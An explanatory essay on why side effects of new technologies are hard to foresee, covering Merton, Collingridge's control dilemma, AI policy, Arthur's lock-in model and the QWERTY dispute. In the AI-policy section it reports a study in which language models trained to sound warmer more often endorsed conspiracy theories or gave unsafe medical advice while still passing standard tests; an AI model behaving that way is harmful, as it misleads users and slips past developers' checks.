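# Why the side effects of new technologies are hard to foresee, and how far the proposed remedies help

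## Unintended, unanticipated and accepted consequences

An unintended consequence is an effect of an action that was not its purpose. For example, a doctor prescribes an older antihistamine to stop a hay fever patient sneezing, and the tablet also makes the patient drowsy. The drowsiness is unintended, but the doctor knew about it, the leaflet in the box warns of it, and the patient has probably decided that it is better than sneezing. Suppose that after ten years on sale the tablet turned out to damage the heart in a few patients, and that neither the manufacturer nor any doctor had thought of this. The heart damage would be both unintended and unanticipated, meaning that the people who acted did not foresee it.

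People have worried about such effects since at least Plato's time. Healy's *The Unanticipated Consequences of Technology* retells a story from Plato in which a god offers writing to King Thamus as an aid to memory. Thamus answers that people will stop using their memories, and that the inventor of an art is not the best judge of the good or harm it will do. Unintended effects can also be welcome. Econlib, an online library of economics, gives the example of Adam Smith's invisible hand, by which traders who seek only their own gain end up serving the public.

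The difference between drowsiness and heart damage matters to anyone who introduces a new technology, because better foresight might have prevented the heart damage but not the drowsiness, which everyone had foreseen before going ahead.

### Effects that somebody foresaw

The social scientist Frank de Zwart argued in 2015 that researchers had lost sight of this difference, and drew a small table to restore it. Singh and Kotasthane (2017), in *Differentiating Unintended Consequences From Unanticipated Ones*, reprint the table and try to improve on it. With the hay fever tablet filled in, it looks like this:

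| | Intended | Unintended |
|---|---|---|
| **Anticipated** | The sneezing stops | The patient is drowsy |
| **Unanticipated** | (empty) | The tablet damages a few hearts |

The cell for intended but unanticipated results is empty because nobody can aim at a result without having it in mind. "Anticipated" here means only that somebody thought of the result, which is weaker than expecting it. A person who buys a lottery ticket intends to win and expects to lose, but has thought of winning. Healy treats a nuclear power station by the sea the same way. The warming of the nearby water is an anticipated effect, and so is a major explosion, however improbable, because engineers consider it when they design the plant. A new species of predatory fish that evolved in the warm water and ate the local stock would be unanticipated.

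Singh and Kotasthane object that the cell for intended but unanticipated effects is empty only if the size of an effect is ignored. If a city builds a tram line for 20,000 passengers a day and 50,000 use it, the extra 30,000 are, on their reasoning, an intended benefit that nobody anticipated. This seems right about amounts, but it doesn't refute de Zwart's point about kinds of effect. Their argument is stronger when they apply it to harm. A factory's planners may correctly predict "some air pollution", but a 75% rise in emissions is very different from a 0.5% rise. Singh and Kotasthane also fault de Zwart for treating unintended effects as bad. A government that withdraws banknotes to catch tax evaders, for example, may also drive out forgeries and push shoppers towards digital payment.

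The confusion between "unanticipated" and "unintended" consequences owes much to Robert Merton, the American sociologist who first studied the subject systematically. His 1936 article was about "unanticipated" consequences, and Healy thinks Merton chose the word with care. In *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1949), however, Merton wrote of "unintended" ones. By then he was trying to explain why customs persist by what they do for a group, whether or not its members intend those effects. A rain dance, for example, brings no rain but may hold the dancers together. People's intentions mattered much more to that argument than their foresight, and Merton used the two words interchangeably.

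Others have also run the two terms together. A sociology dictionary has a single entry for *unintended or unanticipated consequences*, and Econlib defines the "law of unintended consequences" as the rule that actions always have effects that are "unanticipated or unintended". Ordinary English blurs the distinction too, as Singh and Kotasthane point out, because the Cambridge Dictionary gives "happening unexpectedly" as part of the meaning of "unintended".

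De Zwart also objects that when a minister calls some harm an unintended consequence, listeners assume nobody foresaw it and overlook the decision to accept it. Researchers often describe the shortage of girls that followed China's one-child policy as an unintended consequence. It was unintended, but the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh found that officials had foreseen it, told rural cadres to teach the equality of daughters, and kept scholars from discussing the sex ratio. They had accepted the effect, as the patient accepts drowsiness, but other people bore it.

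We cannot tell from a handful of such cases how often consequences described as "unintended" were knowingly accepted. That would take evidence of what the decision-makers knew at the time, and a company that went ahead despite a warning has little reason to publish it. Still, there are signs that such acceptance is common. The preface to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of histories of fourteen hazards, concludes that a lack of political will seems to have mattered even more than a lack of information. Where that is true, no method for foreseeing side effects would have been enough.

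### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

People can put reliable odds on only some of the effects they have thought of. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases in which people can name the possible outcomes and measure their probabilities, and "uncertainty" for cases in which they can name the outcomes but cannot measure the probabilities. An insurer who covers ten thousand houses against fire faces risk in this sense. Later writers added "ignorance" for cases in which people do not know what the outcomes are.

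In *More or less precaution?* (European Environment Agency, 2013), David Gee gives dated examples of risk, uncertainty and ignorance. He counts asbestos as a risk from 1930. He classes antibiotics in animal feed as an uncertainty from 1965, when scientists thought the practice was likely to breed resistance in bacteria that infect people but could not give the odds. The European Union banned antibiotics as growth promoters in 1999. The damage that CFCs, the gases once common in aerosol cans, do to the ozone layer was a matter of ignorance until 1974, because no one had thought of the possibility and so could not estimate its probability.

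These labels apply to each effect of a technology separately. Gee also lists mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, as a matter of ignorance until 1959. So for almost thirty years, asbestos was known to be dangerous but not known to cause this cancer. A factory inspector in 1950 could have written a competent assessment of asbestos dust that omitted mesothelioma, one of its worst effects.

Gee has a separate label, "indeterminacy", for uses that nobody can predict, and gives the example of 1950s shoe shops that X-rayed children's feet. This concerns downstream use, meaning what people do with a technology after its makers release it. A physicist could have known a great deal about what X-rays do to tissue without guessing that shopkeepers would use them to sell shoes.

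According to the summary in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics*, the philosopher Dominic Roser argues that the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no practical difference. Policymakers nearly always have some probability estimate, if only a personal one, and he thinks they should use even a poor estimate if it is the best available. In *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, Stirling (2012) grants that people can always produce such numbers, but argues that under uncertainty reasonable experts will produce different ones, and no calculation can merge them into a single figure that all of them must accept.

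Roser may well be right about how one person should decide, but the argument does not help with ignorance. A chemist in 1960 could have set aside a 5% chance for "some harm from CFCs that we haven't thought of". That might have been sensible, but nobody could have worked out from it that they should measure the ozone layer.

### One future or several

What people can notice also depends on whether they try to predict one future or consider several. Forecasters commit to one course of events, while people running a scenario exercise describe several possible futures and examine a plan against each, without claiming that any of them will happen.

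Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, argued in *Nature* in 2010 that governments ask for a single answer far too often. His best evidence is a set of 63 studies that put a price on the health and environmental damage from different ways of producing energy. Many of the studies gave tiny margins of error or none, so anyone who read just one of these would have come away with a confident answer. But the studies' results differed by many orders of magnitude, and their ranges overlapped so much that a minister could have found support for almost any ranking of the technologies.

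Stirling proposes that advisers set out their competing interpretations and the assumptions behind each, much as members of the Bank of England's interest-rate committee give individual recommendations and their reasons. The European Environment Agency has called for more use of long-term scenarios, arguing that ignorance is widespread and many harms are irreversible.

This is a reasonable case for considering several futures when the odds are unknown, but doing so is a much weaker remedy for ignorance. If the people writing four scenarios have never connected aerosol cans with the upper atmosphere, none of the scenarios will include damage to the ozone layer.

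### Accuracy and coverage

Judging whether one group foresees effects better than another requires measuring accuracy or coverage, which are different. Accuracy is the share of stated predictions that came true. Coverage is the share of actual effects that someone had listed beforehand.

In a hypothetical case, a review done before a product goes on sale lists 20 effects the product might have. Over the next ten years, 12 of them occur, as do 18 effects that were not on the list.

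- Accuracy = listed effects that occurred ÷ all listed effects = 12 ÷ 20 = 60%
- Coverage = listed effects that occurred ÷ all effects that occurred = 12 ÷ (12 + 18) = 40%

(Computer scientists use the same two ratios to test search engines, and call them precision and recall.)

Accuracy and coverage can move in opposite directions. If the reviewers had listed only three safe predictions, and all had come true, their accuracy would have been 100% and their coverage 10%. If they had listed 120 possibilities, of which 21 came true, their accuracy would have dropped to 17.5% and their coverage risen to 70%. A good score on one measure is therefore little evidence of a good score on the other, and a reviewer who fears looking foolish will be tempted to protect accuracy.

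When reviewers list possible side effects, missing a real harm is usually worse than including one that never arrives. A false alarm may waste time or money on an unnecessary safeguard, but if a real harm is left out, nobody watches for it, and people may be hurt for years before anyone makes the connection. According to Gee, the standard methods of epidemiology and toxicology already tend to miss real harms, and readers often take "no evidence of harm" for evidence of safety when nobody has done the research. Research into hazards also gets little funding. By Gee's account, the European Union had a €28.5 billion budget for research on nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology over about two decades, and put only about 3% of it into studying their possible hazards.

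This has limits. Some safeguards are very expensive, so a false alarm can waste a lot of money. Few managers will read to the end of a list of 120 warnings if 99 of them are false. Listing every possible side effect is of little use unless somebody can rank the list.

Coverage is also much harder to measure than accuracy. Measuring accuracy requires the old list and some way to check each item, but measuring coverage requires knowing everything that happened, which nobody ever does. The coverage figure also depends on when it is measured. Our factory inspector's 1950 assessment would have scored better in 1955 than in 1965, because by 1965 mesothelioma had been added to the effects it missed. Somebody must also decide whether "some air pollution" counts as foreseeing a 75% rise, and whether three related harms count as three effects or one.

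People can disagree even about what counts as a harm. Stirling calls this ambiguity and notes that it persists after the effects have arrived. Opponents in the argument over genetically modified crops, for example, may agree about what happened on a farm but disagree about whether the farmer's dependence on a seed company is a harm. A coverage figure is therefore best read as coverage of a particular record, which someone compiled at a particular date for their own reasons.

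Several kinds of evidence bear on how well people foresee effects. Theory, such as Merton's list of causes and David Collingridge's control dilemma (a technology is easy to change while its effects are unknown and hard to change once they are known), gives reasons to expect blind spots but doesn't show how large they are. Researchers can use a formal model to show that a mechanism would produce some outcome under stated assumptions, but not that those assumptions hold in the world. Case histories are good for establishing who knew what, and when. For its 2001 collection, the European Environment Agency asked each author to date the early warnings and trace what people did with them. But editors tend to pick cases that went badly, and every author knows how the case turned out. Audits, in which researchers check old written predictions against events, are the most direct source of figures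 for accuracy, and for coverage too where a decent record of the effects exists. Reports of harm after release add to that record and can reveal effects that nobody had imagined, but they omit unreported harms and often don't show how many people used the product without trouble. Experimenters can isolate a single cause, such as the wording of a question, but the tasks are short and artificial. Studies of developers show what they do about side effects at work, which may not be what would have helped. Ideally, researchers would test a remedy by giving it to some teams and not others, then waiting to see which effects occur. That takes years, so they may instead count how many problems each team can name by the end of the session, though a longer list doesn't necessarily have better coverage.

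## The theoretical reasons foresight is incomplete

Most later theorists of unanticipated consequences start from Robert Merton's 1936 article, in which he asked why people who act with a purpose so often get results they did not expect. He listed several causes, some in the world and others in the people acting. Mica (2015), in *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, gives the list as sociologists now know it: ignorance, complexity, error, immediate interests, basic values, and predictions made public. The cause matters because more research may remedy ignorance but will do little when a manager prefers not to look for side effects.

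### Ignorance, chance and the price of finding out

Merton's argument about ignorance begins with the observation that an act can have different results even when people repeat it as exactly as they can. Suppose a firm installs the same scheduling software in fifty offices. In most of them the staff go home earlier, in some they fill the saved time with meetings, and in a few they return to the paper diary. The firm may now know the odds quite well, but it still can't tell what will happen in the fifty-first office. Merton traced this to a paradox about experience. People have only past cases to guide them, and to use those cases they must treat them as the same kind as the new one, yet no two situations are quite alike. Whenever people ignore a difference that turns out to matter, the result will surprise them.

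This limits accuracy more than coverage. The firm can't predict what the fifty-first office will do, but it can list three possibilities, and one of them will happen unless the staff do something entirely new.

Merton's "chance" consequences are a bigger problem for the list. They depend on so many particular facts that nobody could predict them even roughly from general principles. For example, a nurse might post a video of an odd use for a wound dressing, and an actor with a skin complaint might happen to see it. A chemist who knew everything about the dressing could not have predicted that pharmacies would run out of it in March. Merton thought such cases perhaps deserved a category separate from ignorance, because they involve a limit on what people could conceivably find out, not just on what they happen to know now.

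Merton pointed out that the usual remark after a bad surprise, that we would have seen it coming "if we had known enough", is a tautology, because "enough" means "enough to foresee what happened". The remark leaves open which facts were missing and whether anyone could have got them. It is more useful to ask which study would have revealed the effect, and by what date. If doctors had begun a ten-year study of newly hired asbestos workers in 1930, they would probably have missed mesothelioma, because that cancer usually takes decades to appear.

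Even obtainable knowledge takes time and effort that people also want for other things, and some decisions can't wait. Merton remarked that an economy made up entirely of social engineers would be no more practicable than one made up entirely of laundrymen. He had little patience with people who used these limits as an excuse for acting without thinking, though. His argument shows only that it makes sense to stop looking for consequences at some point.

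The people who choose that point often have the wrong incentive. The legal scholar Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, observes that the benefits of an innovation tend to come quickly and to particular people, while its harms tend to come late and fall on the public. Suppose a £1 million study has a 10% chance of revealing a flaw that would otherwise do £50 million of damage. The study is worth £5 million to society, but only £500,000 to a manufacturer that would have to pay for a tenth of the damage, so the manufacturer will probably skip it.

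### Error, interests and values

People can also have the relevant facts and misuse them. They may misread the present situation, draw the wrong inference about the future, choose the wrong action, or carry out the right one badly. Merton paid particular attention to habit. A procedure that has worked many times becomes automatic, and people stop asking whether the conditions that made it work still hold. For example, a hospital that has replaced its telephones over a weekend three times without trouble may try to replace its patient records system the same way.

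Merton called the next cause the "imperious immediacy of interest", by which he meant that people want the immediate result so badly that they don't consider what else the action will do. He thought that a strong interest often biased people, even though it also gave them a reason to calculate carefully. Institutions can have the same bias. Parson describes an argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters that political pressure leads to overfishing. Nobody knows exactly how large a catch a fish stock can bear, and the pressure pushes officials towards the optimistic end of the range, so boats take too many fish even under laws meant to prevent it.

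Basic values can have a similar effect without any greed. Merton took his example from Max Weber's history of ascetic Protestants, who worked hard and lived plainly because they believed it was their duty, without considering the consequences. Their way of life made them rich, and the riches wore away their asceticism. Similarly, a programmer who believes on principle that all software should be free may publish a lock-picking tool without considering that burglars could use it.

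In these cases somebody less busy, less hopeful or less devout might have foreseen the effect perfectly well.

### Predictions that change what people do

The last of Merton's causes is that a prediction can change the behaviour it predicts. This happens only in human affairs; predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit. When Marx predicted that workers would grow steadily poorer, socialists spread the prediction, and workers organised partly in response. Their unions bargained for better pay, which slowed the process Marx had described.

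Publicity doesn't always defeat the forecaster, as Herbert Simon showed in 1954. Suppose 60% of voters favour a candidate, and for every point by which a published forecast exceeds 50%, half a point of support drifts away to the underdog. A pollster who publishes 60% will see the candidate get 55%. But a pollster who understands the drift can look for a forecast *p* that allows for its own effect:

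*p* = 60 − 0.5 × (*p* − 50)

The solution is about 56.7%, so a pollster who publishes that figure will be right. Simon proved that such a forecast exists whenever the voters' reaction is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast makes only a small change in the vote.

Warnings about technology often meet a sharper reaction, because a regulator either bans a product or does not. Suppose a product will cause 500 deaths if it stays on sale, and the regulator will ban it on any forecast above 100. No published forecast can then be correct, because any number above 100 leads to no deaths and any other number leads to 500. The forecaster should still publish 500, even though it will count as an error, and anyone who audits old warnings should allow for those that did not come true because people heeded them.

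Predictions can also help bring about what they predict. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes what David Collingridge called the "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners fear a shortage, so they forecast high demand and build enough power stations to meet it. Consumers then use more energy because supply is plentiful. The forecast looks accurate, but nobody has learned what demand would have been with fewer power stations.

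### The control dilemma

Collingridge, who wrote on technology policy in Britain from the late 1970s to the early 1990s, put his better-known argument in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). It has a premise about time, one about knowledge and one about power:

- **Time:** a technology passes from an early stage, when few people depend on it, to a later one, when many do.
- **Knowledge:** in the early stage, people cannot know enough about its social harms to justify controlling it, because they learn about those harms mainly by living with the technology.
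- **Power:** by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow", since firms, workers and users have arranged their affairs around the technology.

So people can change a technology easily only while they don't know what to change. According to Parson, Collingridge thought nuclear power was the strongest example of this dilemma. The motor car, which Collingridge also studied, is a simpler one. In the 1900s a British Royal Commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

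The premises are plausible, but they don't show that the right moment never comes. Knowledge usually grows gradually, and so does the cost of change. If the evidence against a pesticide becomes adequate in its sixth year on sale, and farmers could still give it up fairly cheaply until the tenth, regulators have four years to act. If the evidence takes twelve years, they have none. The premises don't determine these dates. Much also depends on how much evidence a government requires to "justify" control, because a regulator who will act on reasonable suspicion has enough knowledge years before one who insists on proof.

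Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, distinguished these three assumptions and argued that they are called into question by "technoscience", research in which understanding a thing and making it are hardly distinct. For example, a biologist who cuts a gene to learn what it does already has a tool for altering it. An early stage at which the technology has no visible uses or backers is then hard to find, and outsiders can examine the researchers' aims from the start. This is a good objection to the assumption about time, but a weaker one to the assumption about knowledge, because an unanticipated effect is by definition not among anybody's aims. Liebert and Schmidt also note that Collingridge himself criticized the dilemma and proposed ways to keep technologies controllable, mainly by choosing ones that people can cheaply correct.

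Parson disputes the premise about knowledge more directly. New technologies often do harm by familiar means. A newly designed engine still burns fuel, so chemists can predict much of what will be in its exhaust before it goes on sale. Parson thinks that most of the big successes in environmental, health and safety regulation over forty years involved harms of this kind. People knew much less about how airliners and nuclear power stations might cause harm, but these were easier to control because competent organisations ran them and engineers could add several independent layers of protection.

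Parson concludes that the record refutes only the extreme version of the dilemma, in which adequate control is impossible. Even the successes he cites often came late. "We put millions of dirty cars on the road first", he writes, and cleaned them up afterwards. This approach works only where the damage is slow and reversible. He also lists the kinds of risk that have been hardest to manage: those with a newly discovered cause, those that depend heavily on how people respond to the technology, and those that come from broad, loosely defined capabilities. General-purpose AI seems to fit at least the last two.

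Genus and Stirling are more sympathetic to Collingridge, and complain that researchers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work. But they find large gaps in that work. He wanted the people whom a technology affects to have a say, yet did not explain how to identify them beforehand or how they could influence richer and better-organised interests. They also think that he paid too little attention to institutions, and that his preference for small steps is poorly suited to problems such as climate change, which may need large and urgent ones.

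The gap about influence affects the argument itself, because Collingridge's premises assume that knowledge comes with time, but people with power can delay it. Genus and Stirling recall his example of Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings came to determine an erroneous limit for safe exposure. Kehoe was medical director of the company that sold the lead additive for petrol. In a case like this, knowledge comes late partly because the technology already has powerful supporters.

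### The evidence dilemma in AI policy

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy that closely resembles the control dilemma. AI systems gain new abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, which may become entrenched. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

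The half about acting early matches Collingridge well, since in both versions people must decide before they know enough. The half about waiting differs, because Collingridge feared that the *technology* would become entrenched, whereas Bengio and colleagues, in their summary, use that word for the *interventions*. They define the drawback of waiting as harm in the meantime, which a government could face even with a technology it could switch off at any time.

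Other versions come closer to Collingridge. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that waiting might "even make mitigation impossible", for instance if capabilities leapt ahead suddenly. In July 2026 the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, introducing its *Preliminary Report*, warned that once the evidence is clear, "it may be too late to act on it". Bengio and colleagues do give reasons for a premise about power, that AI is hard to control once released, though not within their definition. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download, and fixing a model already in use disrupts the organisations that rely on it.

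In one respect, Collingridge's dilemma is worse for AI. He expected people to learn about a technology as it settled down. But the best AI systems improve from month to month and major legislation takes years, so a government that waits for evidence loses power over the technology, and the evidence it gathers may describe a model that few people still use.

In another respect it is better, because some of the missing evidence already exists. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers know what data they trained a model on and what safety problems came up, but often keep this to themselves. A government could get this evidence without waiting, by requiring disclosure. However, disclosure would not reveal problems that developers' own tests miss. In a study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The warmer models were 10 to 30 percentage points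 more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they did about as well as the originals on standard tests.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a developer's answer to the dilemma. The paper accepts that early precautions are more likely to be counterproductive, but rejects waiting for conclusive evidence where the possible harm is severe. It therefore prepares for some risks now and defers others until there is more evidence about the relevant capabilities. Deferral relies on the expectation that AI will not usually improve in large sudden jumps as long as developers increase the inputs smoothly, because with such a jump the evidence and the harm could arrive together.

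### Doubts about how common bad surprises are

None of these arguments shows that side effects usually defeat the purpose of an action. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman examined two centuries of opposition to reform, from the French Revolution through universal suffrage to the welfare state. He found that opponents repeatedly predicted that a reform would achieve the opposite of its aim. Hirschman accepted that such "perverse" effects occur but doubted that they were nearly as common as these critics claimed. Many side effects cancel only part of the benefit. If a seat-belt law saves 1,000 lives, but motorists who feel safer drive carelessly and kill 100 people, the law still saves a net 900 lives.

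Hirschman studied people's arguments about reforms, not how the reforms turned out. He therefore gives good reason to be suspicious when an opponent predicts disaster, but doesn't show how often disaster follows. His target was also narrower than Merton's, because a perverse effect defeats the purpose of the action, while an unanticipated effect need not. CFCs damaged the ozone layer, for example, but still worked as intended in aerosol cans. Perverse effects could therefore be rare even if unanticipated effects are very common.

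Frank de Zwart points out that officials foresee and accept many "unintended" harms. This raises a different difficulty, because from outside, a manager who never considered a harm looks much like one who considered it and went ahead. Merton knew that people misreport their purposes, as when a rider falls off a horse and claims to have been dismounting. De Zwart's minister does the opposite, letting listeners believe that a foreseen harm came as a surprise. Each such case that historians uncover is one that theorists no longer need to explain as a failure of foresight.

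### Limits that effort cannot remove

Most of Merton's causes would matter much less to a developer with unlimited money, no deadline and no stake in the answer. Such a developer could pay for every study, check for errors, question old habits, and consider consequences that a busier or more committed person would ignore. These arguments therefore show that foresight is expensive or that people lack the motive for it. The control dilemma is largely an argument of the same kind, since "costly and slow" refers to expense. But its premise about knowledge goes further when a harm appears only after long or widespread use, because even unlimited money cannot buy thirty years of experience in advance.

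Consequences that depend on chance would still be unforeseeable. The developer could not learn in January about a video that the nurse had not yet thought of making. Nor could the developer publish an accurate forecast if the regulator bans any product forecast to cause more than 100 deaths, because the ban would prevent the predicted deaths. That proof is strict but narrow, because it does not rule out an accurate forecast that is kept secret.

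The most general argument comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by rational means, because anyone who could describe tomorrow's discovery in full would already have made it. Genus and Stirling explain that Collingridge also took from Popper the idea that human error is unavoidable. Popper's argument applies to technology because a technology's effects depend partly on later inventions. The physicists who built the first lasers in 1960 could not have worked out what lasers would do to record shops, because that effect depended on the compact disc and on cheap computer chips.

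Popper's argument rules out a complete list of a technology's effects but still allows a very good one. The argument is consistent with a list that covers 95% of the eventual effects and with one that covers 5%.

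## Models of path dependence

In a large market, thousands of small accidents, such as the nurse's video, often cancel out. But sometimes each person's choice makes the next person more likely to choose the same thing, and then the accidents add up. Economists call such a process path dependent, meaning that its outcome depends on the order of early, often small, events. It can end in lock-in, where switching away from an established technology has become too costly to happen without outside help.

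The best-known model of path dependence comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that random events can commit an economy to a technology that is not necessarily the best, that nobody could have predicted from supply and demand, and that is hard to dislodge with ordinary taxes or subsidies.

### How Arthur's model works

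Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Buyers arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out, and each must choose a technology at once and keep it for good. Half the buyers, type R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, type S, prefer B.

The payoff from a technology rises with the number of people who have already chosen it. Experience may improve the design, or users may gain from being compatible with each other. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, gives the example of railways, where a track gauge is worth more to a railway if more of the lines it connects with use the same gauge.

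| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| **Type R** | *a*R + *r* × *n*A | *b*R + *r* × *n*B |
| **Type S** | *a*S + *s* × *n*A | *b*S + *s* × *n*B |

Here *n*A and *n*B are the numbers of earlier adopters of A and B, and *r* and *s* are how much each earlier adoption of a technology adds to its value for types R and S. The other terms are natural preferences. Type R prefers A, so *a*R is larger than *b*R, and type S prefers B, so *b*S is larger than *a*S.

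At first everyone buys their favourite. But if one technology gets far enough ahead, its popularity outweighs the other type's preference:

- Type S switches to A when *n*A − *n*B > (*b*S − *a*S) ÷ *s*
- Type R switches to B when *n*B − *n*A > (*a*R − *b*R) ÷ *r*

The right-hand side of each line is the strength of a preference, measured in earlier adoptions. Once the lead passes either threshold, both types of buyer choose the leading technology. Each purchase then increases the lead, so the other technology never catches up.

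In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an early version of the work, Arthur (1983) imagined an observer who knows all the payoffs but not the order in which buyers will arrive. To this observer, A's lead rises or falls by one with each buyer, as if by the toss of a coin. If the supply of buyers is unlimited, the lead is certain to reach one of the thresholds eventually.

The result depends on payoffs that rise as a technology becomes more popular. If popularity doesn't affect the payoff, everyone keeps buying their favourite and each technology's share drifts towards half. Shares also drift towards half if popularity lowers the payoff, as with hydroelectric power, where developers use the best dam sites first.

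### A worked example

Suppose joiners and plumbers are choosing between two new brands of cordless tools with incompatible batteries. A joiner values brand A at £119 and brand B at £100, and a plumber values them the other way round. Each earlier buyer of a brand adds £2 to its value for both trades, because more shops then stock its batteries. A lead of 9.5 buyers would therefore offset the £19 preference.

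When A leads by nine, its extra popularity is worth £18, and some plumbers still buy B. When A leads by ten, it is worth £20, and every plumber from then on buys A. The same happens for B if it gets ten ahead.

The chances follow from an old problem in probability, in which two gamblers bet £1 at a time until one of them is broke. The lecture notes *Gambler’s ruin* give the solution for fair bets. If A currently leads by *x*, and either brand needs a lead of 10, then:

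- Chance that A wins = (10 + *x*) ÷ 20
- Average number of further buyers before lock-in = (10 + *x*) × (10 − *x*)

If the brands start level, each has a 50% chance of winning, and lock-in takes 100 buyers on average. If the first two buyers are both joiners, A's chance rises to 12 ÷ 20 = 60%, and lock-in takes another 12 × 8 = 96 buyers on average.

If the hundredth buyer settles the contest in A's favour, A will have sold 55 sets of tools and B 45, which most people would call a close race. The next 1,000 buyers will all choose A, bringing its sales to 1,055 of 1,100 sets, or 96%.

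The cost of reversing the result also grows. When A's lead reaches ten, a discount of just over £1 on brand B would still keep the plumbers buying B. A hundred buyers later, it would take a discount of just over £201. Collingridge's control dilemma includes the same rise in the cost of change.

### What a forecaster could know

Somebody who knew these payoffs exactly could say on the first day that one brand would take nearly the whole market, but not which one. Better market research would not help, because the missing fact is the order in which people's old tools will break. The forecaster does better by watching the lead, since predicting that the leading brand will win is right 60% of the time when it is two ahead and 95% of the time when it is nine ahead.

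Someone who knew which technology would win would still know little about its side effects. Arthur's payoffs include only what the buyer gets, so poisoning the neighbours doesn't change a technology's payoff. The model therefore doesn't identify side effects, but it does give a reason to list them separately for each competing technology. In the 1890s, steam, electricity and petrol all competed to power the motor car. Anticipating the effects of cars would have required a list for each, since a city full of electric cars would have had much cleaner streets. Writing all three lists would have improved coverage but reduced accuracy.

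Arthur thought that petrol cars gained their decisive lead in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars. Manufacturers then switched to petrol and improved the cars further. He cited later engineering studies which found that a well-developed steam car might have been as good, but warned that such claims need caution.

The model simplifies real markets by assuming that buyers cannot wait and that nobody owns either technology or can cut its price to win customers. Arthur also noted that two technologies can share a market if the gains from popularity eventually stop growing. In cotton spinning, two kinds of machine coexisted into the 1920s because manufacturers had access to different grades of raw cotton. Arthur wrote that it was still to be shown whether the model describes much of the real economy.

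### The QWERTY keyboard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, by the economic historian Paul David (1985), contains the most famous example. David describes how Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his typewriter because the metal bars that carried the letters kept jamming. The gunmaker Remington bought the manufacturing rights in 1873 and made the last changes, which put all the letters of "TYPE WRITER" in the top row so that salesmen could type it quickly. The machine sold badly at first. By 1880 there were probably only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters in the United States, and rivals soon offered other layouts, including one whose main row had the letters to spell over 70% of English words.

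David thinks touch typing decided the contest between keyboard layouts. It appeared in the late 1880s, and its first users learned it on Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Firms then bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave more typists a reason to learn it. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists could not easily change their habits, so from about 1895 the rival manufacturers offered QWERTY too.

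David argued that QWERTY had persisted even though it was "the wrong system". August Dvorak had patented another layout in the 1930s, and David reported that in US Navy experiments, typists who switched to it made up the cost of their retraining within ten days of returning to full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that they could find virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak. They explain why in a magazine version, *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). They eventually found the Navy's report on its typing experiment at an organisation that promotes Dvorak's keyboard. In the experiment, 14 typists who switched to Dvorak gained 75% in speed, and 18 who took further training on QWERTY gained 28%. But the Navy compared the first test with the last for the Dvorak typists, and the average of the first four tests with the average of the last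 four for the QWERTY typists. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. According to a later investigator, Dvorak himself, who owned the keyboard's patent, ran the experiment.

A better test followed in 1956, when the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government, was considering a switch to Dvorak. Ten typists trained on Dvorak for four hours a day and needed well over 25 days to match their old QWERTY speed. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of matched skill, and the QWERTY group improved faster. The government kept QWERTY (Library of Congress, 2023).

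This is strong evidence against the claim that retraining pays for itself in ten days, but weaker evidence about the layouts themselves, because there were only twenty typists and all of them had learned QWERTY first. A fair test of the keyboards would start with beginners. Dvorak's own studies used beginners, but he compared pupils of different ages at different schools. Studies of finger movements have found differences of only a few percentage points between the layouts. Liebowitz and Margolis call the story of the Dvorak keyboard's superiority a myth or even a hoax, and "myth" seems fair for the large claims.

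David was not persuaded, and answered his critics in a 1999 paper, *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*

### Harmless, regretted and avoidable lock-in

Liebowitz and Margolis also thought economists were using one term for very different situations. Their *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* distinguishes three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, as when a country settles on driving on the left. In the second, people later regret the choice but could not have known better when they made it. In the third, they could have avoided it, because somebody knew of a better option that they could feasibly have adopted. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that the first two are common and that only the third shows a market failing.

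Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that the third kind happens often, because whoever knows that a technology is better can usually profit from promoting it. In one of Arthur's examples, the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from B, and everyone chooses A, although B would be the better choice if more than thirty people adopted it. Liebowitz and Margolis answer that B's owner could pay early adopters to choose it and recover the money from later ones. They add that if buyers know the payoffs and expect a large market, choosing B together is a stable outcome. But choosing A together is also stable if each buyer expects the others to choose A. Their point about owners is stronger, though it doesn't apply to a technology that nobody owns, which is the case Arthur modelled.

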